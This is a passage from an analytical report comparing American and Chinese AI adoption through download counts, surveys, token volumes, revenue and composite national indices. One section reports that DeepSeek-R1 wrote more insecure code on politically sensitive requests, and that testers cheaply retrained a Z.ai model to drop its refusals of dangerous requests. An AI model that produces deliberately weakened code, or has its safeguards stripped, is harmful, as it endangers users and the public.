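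| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | over 250 billion | 12 million |
| GLM-5, compressed version | Z.ai | over 250 billion | 8 million |

Moonshot and Z.ai make some of China's most capable models, but these get few downloads because they are too large for most users' computers. A model with 2 billion parameters can run on an ordinary laptop. According to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), which covers Hugging Face's summer report, models under 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads where the size is known, and models over 100 billion account for 1 percent.

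China also leads in downloads of large models, so small models alone do not explain its overall lead. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models with 100 to 250 billion parameters and the ten most downloaded with more than 250 billion. The Chinese models on the two lists have 114 million downloads and the American ones 62 million, a ratio of 1.8 to one, slightly larger than China's lead across all sizes.

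To compare models more fairly, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads *t* days after release by the downloads that the tenth-placed model of similar size had at the same age:

relative adoption = *D*(*t*) / *C*₁₀(*t*).

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 1. Kimi K2.5 reached 9.6 after 90 days. American developers can evidently still release very popular open models, but few have done so.

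### How far the counts can be trusted

Automated downloads are the most serious problem. Developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, test it automatically with OPT-125M, an old and tiny Meta model that hardly anyone uses. Each test adds to Meta's download total.

Suppose a software company uses such a system to test 100 code changes a day, each on 20 fresh machines with no saved copy of the model. The system would download the model 2,000 times a day, or 730,000 times a year, even if no customer used it. Fewer than 600 such systems, all testing with a small Qwen model for a year, would account for China's entire lead of 428 million downloads in March 2026. If they tested with Llama instead, the download counts would understate China's lead. Counting at most one download per user per day would cut each system's yearly contribution from 730,000 to 365, provided that all its machines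 appeared as the same user.

Removing repeats may change which Chinese developer comes first. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen had at least two and a half times as many downloads as DeepSeek in September 2025. Longpre and colleagues, who removed repeats and left out older models, gave DeepSeek 9.6 percent of the past year's downloads and Qwen 4.6 percent. Part of the reversal may come from how copies were counted, since other organisations publish many compressed versions of Qwen under their own names.

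Repackaged copies of models also distort the national shares of downloads. Three groups that mainly compress or repackage other people's models received over 22 percent of recent downloads. Unless researchers trace each copy to the original model, a Chinese model downloaded from one of these groups may not count as Chinese.

Copies can also inflate counts of derivatives. Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives that only convert a model for use on a personal computer. Alibaba told Fortune in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, but 凤凰网 cited a Hugging Face figure of just over 170,000 at the end of November. Alibaba's count may include copies or models on other sites. Qwen is the most popular model to build on by either count, but making a compressed copy takes far less commitment than building a new product.

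Other errors lead to undercounting. Lambert and Brand's totals omit ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, so they miss much of the use inside China. A cloud company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Developers also don't have to name the parent of a derivative, or publish the derivative at all.

The largest omission from download and derivative counts is closed models, which customers use through an interface without downloading them. Longpre and colleagues cite research by Nagle and Yue that put closed models' share at 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue in 2025. If Chinese open models had 70 percent of open-model usage, they would have 14 percent of all usage.

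OpenRouter includes closed models, and in July 2026 its six most used models were all Chinese, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 seventh, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. But Longpre and colleagues consider the service a poor sample because it has a limited range of users and favours models that are hard to reach elsewhere. Its figures exclude Claude usage bought directly from Anthropic. OpenRouter also counts tokens, so a few heavy users can move a model up the ranking. A model that Xiaomi released in December 2025 reached 27 percent of the open-model total within about a month.

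OpenRouter's data is still useful because it measures model use rather than downloads. Its figures agree with the download counts, which makes it hard to dismiss China's lead among open models as a result of automated testing.

### Inside American companies

The best evidence of how people use the models comes from the House committees' investigation, published on 20 November 2026. The committees obtained documents and briefings from three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States to handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and to summarise 250,000 support cases and calls. A single download could supply the model for all of the roughly 29 million exchanges in a year.

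The food-delivery company DoorDash approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) explains that DoorDash counted any family that had cost at least $5,000 to run, so it may have spent as little as $125,000 on all 25. DoorDash gives simpler code reviews to a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and harder ones to an American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery.

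Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the parent model. A count of derivatives on Hugging Face would probably have missed Composer 2, one of the most important derivatives in the American software industry.

The three companies show that serious commercial use exists, but not how common it is, because the committees chose them as illustrations. Spending figures would not measure it either, because some users, including Airbnb and DoorDash, have paid Chinese developers nothing.

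### Do downloads bring influence?

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American phone networks because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. They add that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described China's approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

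DoorDash's evidence fits that comparison poorly. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Switching from American to Chinese models is also easy. According to Fortune (2026), the startup Lindy dropped Anthropic's tools altogether for DeepSeek's V4 models. Customers who leave an American supplier that quickly could also leave a Chinese one.

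An open-weight model can make its user more independent. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that a government holding a model's parameters controls the capability on its own terms, since no supplier can withdraw it. This is true of the version the government already has, but it would still depend on the developer for a better one, and developers can change the terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. This gives Moonshot a way to earn money from some downloads, but only while customers prefer its newest model to a rival's.

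Influence over technical standards could last longer. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. There are signs of this cycle in the United States. 腾讯科技 reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Many came from Nvidia and AMD, which adapt models to run well on their own chips. This gives Chinese developers free engineering and the chipmakers popular models that show off their hardware.

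But the most popular developer to build on has changed quickly. Models from the French company Mistral accounted for 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023, Meta's for 44 percent in August 2024 and Alibaba's for 69 percent in February 2026. If leading in derivatives kept developers from switching, Mistral and Meta should have held their leads for longer. Alibaba's lead is larger than theirs were and might last longer, but the changes so far support the view that a free model is easy to replace.

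Embedded censorship is harder to dismiss because it stays in a model wherever the model runs. Just Security concedes that running a Chinese model on American servers keeps users' data out of China, but the model may still deny the Tiananmen Square massacre or present Beijing's territorial claims as fact. CAISI has found that each new model aligns more closely with the Communist Party's positions, in English as well as Mandarin. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics.

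Users can retrain a model and perhaps remove its censorship. Bot Mutiny reports that testers cut one Z.ai model's refusal rate for dangerous requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Changing its answers about Taiwan might be similarly cheap. Few companies would bother, though, if they only wanted a model to summarise support calls, and those using a product like Composer 2 may not know that it contains a Chinese model. The censorship matters little in Airbnb's customer service but would matter much more in a search engine or a school, and download counts don't distinguish between these uses.

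## Adoption of AI across the two economies

Surveys of people and firms come closer than download counts to measuring real use, and they include closed models. China has far more users than the United States, but American companies earn far more from generative AI. By mid-2026, more than 700 million people in China used it, about twice the American population.

### People

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that tracks internet use, published the 700 million figure in September. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) adds that the penetration rate had passed 50 percent. Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025) and Huanqiu, another Chinese news outlet, reported CNNIC's earlier figures:

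| Date | Users | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.6% |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% |
| June 2026 | over 700 million | over 50% |

The number of AI users in China doubled in the first half of 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. Most of them use AI as a chatbot. According to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026), 76 percent ask it questions, 48 percent process images or videos, and 38 percent work on text.

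The closest American equivalent is the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of working-age adults. In November 2025, 50 percent of adults used generative AI outside work and 41 percent of workers used it for their jobs, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The shares were 36 and 33 percent in August 2024.

The two rates of about 50 percent are not directly comparable, because CNNIC divides by the whole population, including small children and the very old. China has about 975 million people of working age. If all 700 million users were among them, the Chinese rate would be 72 percent, so the comparable rate is between 50 and 72 percent. The American figure is also seven months older. If use outside work kept growing at the same pace, the American rate reached about 57 percent by June 2026. China may well have a higher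 share of users than the United States, but these surveys are not enough to tell.

### Microsoft's ranking

Microsoft's quarterly reports, which rank economies by the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, show nearly the opposite. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranked the United States 21st, at 31.3 percent, and China near 70th, at 16.4 percent, level with Guatemala and Peru. In the second quarter the American share rose to 33.0 percent but the country stayed 21st, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

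By Microsoft's measure, 16.4 percent of working-age people in China use AI. That is 160 million users, less than a quarter of CNNIC's total but more than twice the number of American users by the same measure.

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the calculation. Microsoft starts with anonymous diagnostic data from Windows computers, which show who visits a list of AI services. It then scales the result up to the population:

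AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor.

Microsoft finally subtracts an estimate of the people it has counted on both desktop and mobile.

Each step works less well in China. Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft has limited data from parts of the country. They estimate phone use from the general ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, although many Chinese people use AI through phone apps. Their list of services includes DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen but leaves out ByteDance's Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots.

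The apps missing from Microsoft's data probably explain why its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives DeepSeek 89 percent of the Chinese market. Doubao had more monthly users than DeepSeek by August 2025, according to the Chinese data firm QuestMobile, so the 89 percent can only be DeepSeek's share among the services that Microsoft tracks.

For countries where few Windows users agree to share their data, Microsoft also mixes the national figure with the global average, giving the average more weight where fewer people share. For example, if 30 percent of a country's Microsoft users use AI, the global average is 15 percent, and people in that country share data at half the usual rate, Microsoft would enter 22.5 percent into the formula.

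Microsoft's figures are also lower than survey results in the United States, but by less. In late 2025 the American survey's rate was 50 percent, 1.8 times Microsoft's 28.3 percent. CNNIC's December rate was 2.6 times Microsoft's figure for China, even before adjusting for children and the elderly. Either Microsoft misses an unusually large number of Chinese users or CNNIC counts too many.

The first explanation is more likely, at least for recent growth. Microsoft's figure for China rose by only 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, or about a million people, while CNNIC counted roughly 100 million new users in six months. In an earlier CNNIC survey, cited by China Daily (2025), more than 90 percent of users named Chinese models as their first choice, and American companies have little data on that use.

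The ranking therefore compares China with the United States poorly, but it works better for countries that mostly use American services. The United States builds the best models but trails the United Arab Emirates (70 percent) and France (48 percent in the first quarter), which fits Ding's argument that inventing a technology and spreading it are different achievements.

### Firms

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of firms whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent said they had, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

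Most firms are small, and small firms use AI less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), based on a more detailed version of the survey, found that 18 percent of firms used AI and that those firms had 32 percent of employees. Use was highest in information, professional services and finance, where 50 to 60 percent of very large firms had adopted it. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer.

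China's official figure covers only manufacturers with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million). Wang Weiming, chief engineer at the industry ministry, said in summer 2026 that over 30 percent of them applied AI, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). The figure leaves out small manufacturers and all businesses outside manufacturing, such as banks, shops and law firms. It is closer to the American figure of 32 percent weighted by employment, which also reflects larger firms, than to the 18 percent for American firms. The comparison is still inexact because the American figure covers the whole economy.

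In 2024 the American software company SAS surveyed organisations in China and the United States, asking the same questions in both countries. It found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones, but 19 percent of Chinese organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 24 percent of American ones.

In a hypothetical example, 18 of every 100 firms in each of two countries used AI in the past two weeks. Another 20 used it earlier in the year, perhaps to write a single advertisement. A further 15 have not used it in any function but say they have a pilot project. Depending on the wording of the question, a survey in either country could report an adoption rate of 18%, 38% or 53%.

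| Question | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|
| Did you use AI in the past two weeks? | 18 |
| Did you use AI for any function in the past year? | 38 |
| Have you used AI in the past year, or do you have a pilot? | 53 |

If one country surveys firms using the first question and the other uses the third, adoption appears three times as high in the country using the third, even though the firms are identical.

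Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked American firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions", which also covers activities such as marketing and bookkeeping. The Federal Reserve (2026) puts adoption at around 9 percent in mid-2025 under the old question and about 18 percent at the end of the year under the new one. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that adoption had been growing by 68 percent a year before the change. At that pace, adoption would have reached about 12 percent by December, so the new wording probably accounts for most of the apparent doubling.

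The choice of sample can affect a survey's adoption figure as much as the wording of its questions. Misra and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 78 percent of companies used AI in at least one function. McKinsey surveys managers around the world, many at large companies, while the Census Bureau's sample includes small businesses such as corner shops.

### Tokens

Chinese officials tend to measure adoption by the number of tokens that AI models process. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) reports that daily usage rose from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. By June it had passed 500 trillion, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

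That is over 700,000 tokens per Chinese user per day, roughly the length of *War and Peace*. Software must therefore account for most of the usage. An agent repeatedly processes its instructions, documents and earlier steps as it works, and each pass adds to the count. A badly designed agent can use many more tokens to do the same amount of useful work.

The Chinese numbers are also hard to reconcile with one another. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) describes a forecast for the whole year, an average of 274 trillion tokens a day. But if daily use stayed at March's 140 trillion until the end of June, then rose to the June figure of 500 trillion and stayed there through December, the last nine months alone would total 105 quadrillion. The forecasters may have used a narrower definition, or the June figure may include use that the March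 figure left out.

Nobody publishes a national total of tokens processed for the United States. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day, across all its products and countries. ByteDance reported over 50 trillion a day that December. The two companies were handling similar volumes, but a token from a small model that summarises search results takes far less computing power than one from a frontier model, and may be worth far less to the user.

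### Revenue

China's broadest official totals are a poor measure of spending on AI. Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026) reports that the country's data industry reached 6.78 trillion yuan, or about $1 trillion, in 2025. That total includes AI applications and token sales, but also many other kinds of data products and software. China Daily gives a narrower figure for the AI industry of over 700 billion yuan, or close to $100 billion, in 2024. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $3.7 billion, so the Chinese figure must cover much more than selling access to models.

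Company accounts allow a better comparison. MiniMax, one of China's leading independent developers, had revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, or about $6 million a month, most of it from abroad. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion by the end of that year, or about $1.7 billion a month.

Prices explain part of the difference. DeepSeek must sell 67 output tokens from V4.1 Flash to earn what Anthropic earns from one token of Fable 5.2. A country with cheap models can therefore have high use but low revenue.

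The comparison also leaves out China's largest technology companies. ByteDance and Alibaba offer free assistants that bring people to their other services, so some of the return appears as advertising, shopping or cloud revenue. Still, American developers' much larger revenue helps them pay for chips and is good evidence that customers find the models valuable.

### AI Plus

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan for adopting AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for intelligent devices, agents and similar applications to exceed a penetration rate of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

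Whether China is on course for its 70 percent target depends on what officials count. If they used CNNIC's figure for the share of people who use generative AI, China would be roughly on course. That share rose by about 13.5 percentage points in the year to June 2026, and at the same pace it would reach 70 percent at the end of 2027. The target would be easy to meet if every new phone with a built-in assistant counted, but extremely hard if 70 percent of firms had to rely on agents for important work.

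The plan gives local officials and state-owned companies a reason to adopt AI, and also a reason to report that they have. The quality of adoption matters because most of the smart factories in the ministry's count are at the basic level. Xinhua reports more than 56,000 at that level and over 9,000 at the advanced level, but only about 500 at the "excellent" level and 15 at the top.

### Robots

Industrial robots are often mentioned as proof that China is ahead in applying AI. In 2024 China installed 295,000 of them, more than half of the world's total, and the United States installed 34,200, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

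Much of that lead comes from the size of China's manufacturing sector. China has roughly 100 million factory workers and the United States about 13 million. Per 10,000 workers, China installed about 30 robots and the United States about 26. The federation's widely quoted figures for robots in use in 2023 show a larger Chinese lead, 470 per 10,000 workers against 295. But China had 1.76 million robots in use that year, so a density of 470 implies only 37 million factory workers. Dividing by all 100 million gives about 176 robots per 10,000 workers, well below the American figure.

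Adopting industrial robots is different from adopting AI, because most of these robots repeat programmed movements, such as welding the same joint on every car, and need no AI model. But they give China engineers, suppliers and production lines that could help it use more capable robots later.

### Who applies AI better?

People who think China is ahead point to its factories, its government and its prices. China has the world's largest manufacturing sector, so a useful application can spread across many production lines. Wang says inspection by AI cameras that find microscopic defects is more than six times as efficient as human inspection. The state can push hospitals, schools and state-owned companies to adopt AI together, and cheap open-weight models keep their costs down.

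This case is convincing on the number of users and plausible for factories. It is weaker on how much work AI does, because the evidence is mostly user counts, token totals and selected success stories. The success of a factory inspection camera may also depend little on language models, which are the main subject of the rest of the US–China comparison.

One argument for an American advantage in adoption is that many American firms already keep their documents, customer records and accounts in online business software, so their suppliers can add AI to tools that employees use every day. Chinese firms buy less of this software, and large ones often prefer custom systems on their own machines. The research firm Canalys put spending on cloud infrastructure in mainland China at $40 billion in 2024. Amazon's cloud business alone had revenue of $108 billion that year, though from customers worldwide.

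Chinese firms' reluctance to pay for software also hinders adoption. Suppliers that can charge very little have less money to adapt a model to a hospital's records or a factory's accounts, which is often the difficult part. Open-weight models partly make up for this because a firm with good engineers can adapt them itself, though smaller firms usually can't.

The United States probably leads in office work and software development, where its companies already earn large sums from AI. China probably leads in mass consumer use and may lead in manufacturing. These strengths reflect the mix of industries in each economy. For example, a law firm has more use for a frontier language model than a steelworks, which may gain more from a cheap camera system.

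### Productivity

If one country were using AI much better than the other, its output per hour of work should eventually grow faster. National statistics do not yet clearly show such an effect in either country.

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, who run the Real-Time Population Survey, estimated that generative AI saved 1.4 percent of all American working hours in late 2024. Even if firms had turned all of that time into extra output, it would have added only about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the two years after ChatGPT's release. Productivity growth often varies by more than that for other reasons.

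Software development shows larger changes. Microsoft reports that developers worldwide uploaded code to GitHub, the main code-sharing site, 78 percent more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Employment of software developers in the United States also rose about 4 percent in the year to March. More uploads don't necessarily mean more useful software, because an AI agent may upload many small changes or code that someone later has to repair.

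China's official figure for output per worker grew by 4.9 percent in 2024, compared with 6.2 percent in 2019, before generative AI was in wide use. A property slump and weak consumer demand also held back growth, so the slowdown doesn't show that AI has failed. The figure also measures output per worker rather than per hour, so it can rise simply because people work longer.

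## Composite national indices

China leads in AI users and patents, and the United States leads in chips and revenue. To compare the countries overall, a composite index rescales, weights and adds many indicators to give each country a single score. The main AI indices all rank the United States first and China second, but China's score ranges from less than half of the American score on some indices to more than nine tenths of it on others.

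### How an index is built

Compilers of a composite index start by choosing its indicators. The indicators in Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool include journal papers, private investment and AI laws passed, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). The choice of indicators can determine which country ranks first. MoneyWeek's *China takes the lead in the global AI tech race* contrasts a Harvard index, which put the United States first in all five technologies it covered, with a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which covers research and found China decisively ahead in crucial areas.

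The compilers also have to assume that more of each thing they measure is better. Harvard's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Belfer Center, 2025) counts AI-related laws as a strength, though a law may just as easily slow AI down.

Index builders then fill gaps in the data. The Belfer Center estimates missing values from a country's population, GDP and GDP per person. *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）*, a global index of AI governance from 全球人工智能创新治理中心 compiled by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, uses the values of the most similar countries. Both methods assume that a country is typical of its kind. That is reasonable for a medium-sized European country, but the United States and China have no close equivalents.

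Then comes rescaling, usually by the min–max formula:

score = 100 × (*x* − min) / (max − min).

Here *x* is the country's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values among the countries in the index. This puts dollars and patents on one scale, but it makes each country's score depend on which other countries are in the index. If three countries have 100, 60 and 20 supercomputers, the country with 60 scores 50. If the compilers add a country with none, that score rises to 60, even though the country still has 60 supercomputers.

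Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, avoid this by scaling scores between fixed anchors, such as an international benchmark or a policy goal, instead of the lowest and highest values. Scores then stay comparable from year to year, but someone has to choose the anchors.

Compilers often take logarithms of very uneven indicators before rescaling them. The Fudan researchers do so for nearly half of their 37 indicators, including the computing power of chip clusters. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. If the smallest country in an index had 2,000, China would score 14 without logarithms and 78 with them, while the United States would score 100 either way. Logarithms are useful for comparing how good each country's models can be, since each doubling of computing power brings a roughly similar improvement. They are misleading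 for comparing how many copies of a model each country can run, because seven times the chips can run roughly seven times the copies.

Finally, the compilers multiply each score *s* by a weight *w* and add the results:

index = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

An index's weights determine how much a lead in one component offsets a deficit in another. For AI, the Belfer Center gives 20 percent each to funding and human capital, 15 percent each to algorithms, computing power and data, 10 percent to the accuracy of the best models, and 2.5 percent each to regulation and a country's international role. A country can therefore make up for a 10-point deficit in model accuracy with a 5-point advantage in funding.

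### Five indices

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes Stanford's method, in which a panel of experts sets the weights. The 2025 edition's scores come from the website AIgazine. Stanford HAI planned to update the tool by the end of 2026.

The British news outlet Tortoise Media started the Global AI Index. Neodata's *The Global AI Index 2024* lists the United States at 100 points and China at 53, while Coughlin (2025) lists China at 54.

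The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body, compiles a global AI innovation index with Peking University. The index covers basic support, resources and environment, research, industry and applications, and international cooperation. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports the latest scores.

| Index | Edition | Coverage | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | 2025 | 36 countries, 42 indicators | 78.6 | 37.0 |
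| Global AI Index | 2024 | 83 countries | 100 | 53 |
| Critical and Emerging Technologies Index, AI part | 2025 | 25 countries, 8 pillars | First | Second |
| Chinese AI innovation index | 2026 | 46 countries, 41 indicators | 78.4 | 60.5 |
| Fudan AI governance index | 2026 | 40 countries, 37 indicators | 77.5 | 71.4 |

The components of an index can measure less than their names suggest. The Belfer Center's index measures "computing power" by the number of ranked supercomputers, "data" by internet users and broadband subscriptions, and "human capital" by AI publications. Its finding that China leads in data and human capital is therefore based on counts of internet users, broadband subscriptions and papers. The Belfer Center acknowledges that publications are an imperfect measure of talent and that supercomputer rankings leave out computing power built for AI.

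The gap in the Fudan index is small largely because of how the index is weighted. Capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability each count for a quarter. On capability, the United States scores 95.9 and China a little under 78. On inclusiveness, which covers open-weight models and aid to poorer countries, China leads 75.1 to 60.4. Without inclusiveness, the overall US lead would be 13 points instead of 6.

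The weights of individual indicators are even odder, because the Fudan researchers weight the parts equally at every level, so an indicator counts for more when its group contains fewer indicators. The number of AI incidents in a country makes up 4.2 percent of the total, twice the 2.1 percent given to the computing power of its chip clusters.

The Fudan researchers argue that existing indices favour technical and economic strength because rich countries have it, whereas most of the world's people care more about whether they can get and afford AI. That is a fair reason to build an index around access and affordability, but the result is a poor measure of which country has the better AI.

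### What a change of weights does

Li and Yin score the United States 68.1 and China 59.4, a gap of 8.7 points. Their seven dimensions contribute the following points:

| Dimension | Weight | US | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 11.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 14.8 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 12.9 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 9.0 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
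| AI for science | 10% | 7.2 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Social impact | 10% | 4.1 | 7.0 | −2.9 |

Policy and governance has a tenth of the weight but accounts for 3.6 points of the 8.7-point gap, more than technical performance, the dimension that covers frontier models. Li and Yin attribute the American score to more mature governance and a sharp rise in federal and state action on AI legislation. Part of the data comes from another composite index, which measures governments' readiness for AI, so that index's weights also affect the result.

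Anyone who doubts that legislation belongs in a measure of AI strength can remove it. The American total falls to 59.2 and the Chinese one to 54.1, out of a possible 90. Dividing both by 0.9 restores the 100-point scale. The next table does the same for other changes:

| Change | US | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 59.4 | 8.7 |
| Halve the weight of policy and governance | 67.0 | 59.7 | 7.3 |
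| Remove policy and governance | 65.8 | 60.1 | 5.7 |
| Remove social impact | 71.1 | 58.2 | 12.9 |
| Remove both | 68.9 | 58.9 | 10.0 |

China's high score for social impact is just as open to challenge, because Li and Yin justify it partly by the country's installations of industrial robots, most of which need no AI model. Removing a tenth of the index moves the gap anywhere from 5.7 to 12.9 points, depending on which tenth is removed.

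The order of the two countries is much more robust. China would overtake the United States only if social impact had about 31 percent of the weight, three times its present share. In biotechnology, by contrast, the countries are close, and the Belfer Center notes that small changes to its weights can put China first.

### Totals, double counting and old data

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but nearly thirty times as much per person. Totals are the better guide to who can train a frontier model, because a training run needs the same number of chips regardless of the country's population. Per-person figures better indicate how widely people could use AI in everyday life.

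The Global AI Index combines a country's total capacity with its capacity relative to population and economy, as Security Informed explains, and ranks Singapore third, ahead of Britain and France. The UN's Global Innovation Index relies heavily on figures adjusted for a country's size, so a higher rank does not imply greater total technological power. It put Switzerland first in 2026, the United States third and China tenth (金, 2026, *中国位居2026全球创新指数第十*).

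Double counting is harder to spot. The Fudan researchers use Epoch AI's list to measure both the number of notable models and the supply of open-weight models, so a notable open-weight model from DeepSeek counts under both capability and inclusiveness, while a closed model from Anthropic counts only under capability. In the Belfer Center's index, the number of notable models and the combined accuracy of a country's top models both rise when a country has more good models. If the two always rose and fell together, they would act as one indicator with a weight of 25 percent.

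Adding inputs, such as investment and chips, to outputs, such as good models, causes a related problem. Suppose two countries' models both score 80, but the first country scores 90 for spending and the second scores 30. With equal weights, the first gets 85 overall and the second 55, although the second achieved the same result with less. Chinese developers' efficiency can lower China's score in this way.

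The Chinese innovation index estimates efficiency separately by dividing models' scores on an intelligence index by the computing power used to train them. By this measure, leading Chinese models are 30.4 percent more efficient than American ones. But the ratio favors smaller models, because doubling the computing power does not come close to doubling the score.

Old data are a bigger problem in AI than in most fields. An index whose data are a year or more old cannot detect a lag of six months. The Belfer Center's index, published in June 2025, used mainly data from 2023. It ranked China and Europe roughly level behind the United States, although DeepSeek had released R1 five months earlier. Li and Yin acknowledge that their index does not fully capture the surge in new models in 2024. The Global AI Index accepts data from as far back as 2019, according to The IP Wave. Even the Fudan researchers,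 who collected data until May 2026, stopped two months before Kimi K3 was released.

### When strength hides a bottleneck

Adding scores also assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. This is only partly true in AI, because a country without chips cannot train a large model, however many researchers it has.

A geometric mean penalises imbalance. For two equally weighted scores it is the square root of their product, √(*s*₁*s*₂), instead of half their sum. Take talent, measured by where the authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference work, and AI compute, and score each country as a percentage of the leader:

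| | US | China |
|---|---|---|
| Top researchers | 86 | 100 |
| AI compute | 100 | 14 |
| Arithmetic mean | 93 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | 93 | 37 |

Under the geometric mean, the American score barely changes because the country is strong in both. China's falls by 20 points, which widens the gap from 36 to 56. The arithmetic mean understates China's handicap, but the geometric mean probably exaggerates it, since skilled researchers can get by with somewhat less computing power and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

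Switching to a geometric mean doesn't always favour the United States. With Li and Yin's dimensions and weights, it narrows the American lead from 8.7 to 7.5 points, because it penalises the most lopsided score in their data, America's 41 out of 100 for social impact. But having fewer factory robots does not stop a country from building frontier models in the way a lack of chips does, so the penalty makes the result worse. Compilers therefore have to know which weaknesses are bottlenecks before they choose a formula.

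### What an index is good for

The best defence of an index is that it puts the indicators and weights on paper, where others can dispute them. Everyone who judges two countries' overall strength weighs different factors, but most people do it in their heads. TechRepublic's *Stanford Report* notes that users of the Vibrancy Tool can set their own weights, and the Belfer Center offers sliders for the same purpose. Governments seem to find such comparisons useful. In a survey by the UN agency behind the Global Innovation Index, 93 of 120 member states reported using that index to improve their innovation policy or data.

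An index can also track change if its method stays the same. 郜 (2025) reported that the American lead in the Chinese innovation index was 22.0 points for 2023 and 20.0 for 2024. The lead fell to 18.0 for 2025 because China's score rose by 2.5 points that year while the US score rose by 0.5.

The individual indicators are more useful than the total score. The gap narrowed by more than ten points on each of four indicators: data centres, influential models, open-source activity and patents per person. However, patents have been a poor guide to frontier models. The gap in venture investment widened. These changes differ greatly in their importance for frontier AI.

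Stanford's ranking has moved in the opposite direction, with the American lead widening, as Ray Perrault, who helps lead the AI Index, explains in Stanford HAI's *US Ahead In AI Innovation, Easily Surpassing China In Stanford’s New Ranking*. The two trends rest on different indicators and may cover different years, so neither refutes the other.

Changes to an index's method can affect rankings more than real progress does. Saudi Arabia rose from 31st to 14th in the Global AI Index in 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024*. The compilers added new indicators and expanded the index from 62 countries to 83 that same year, so the ranking alone cannot show how much of the rise reflects real progress.

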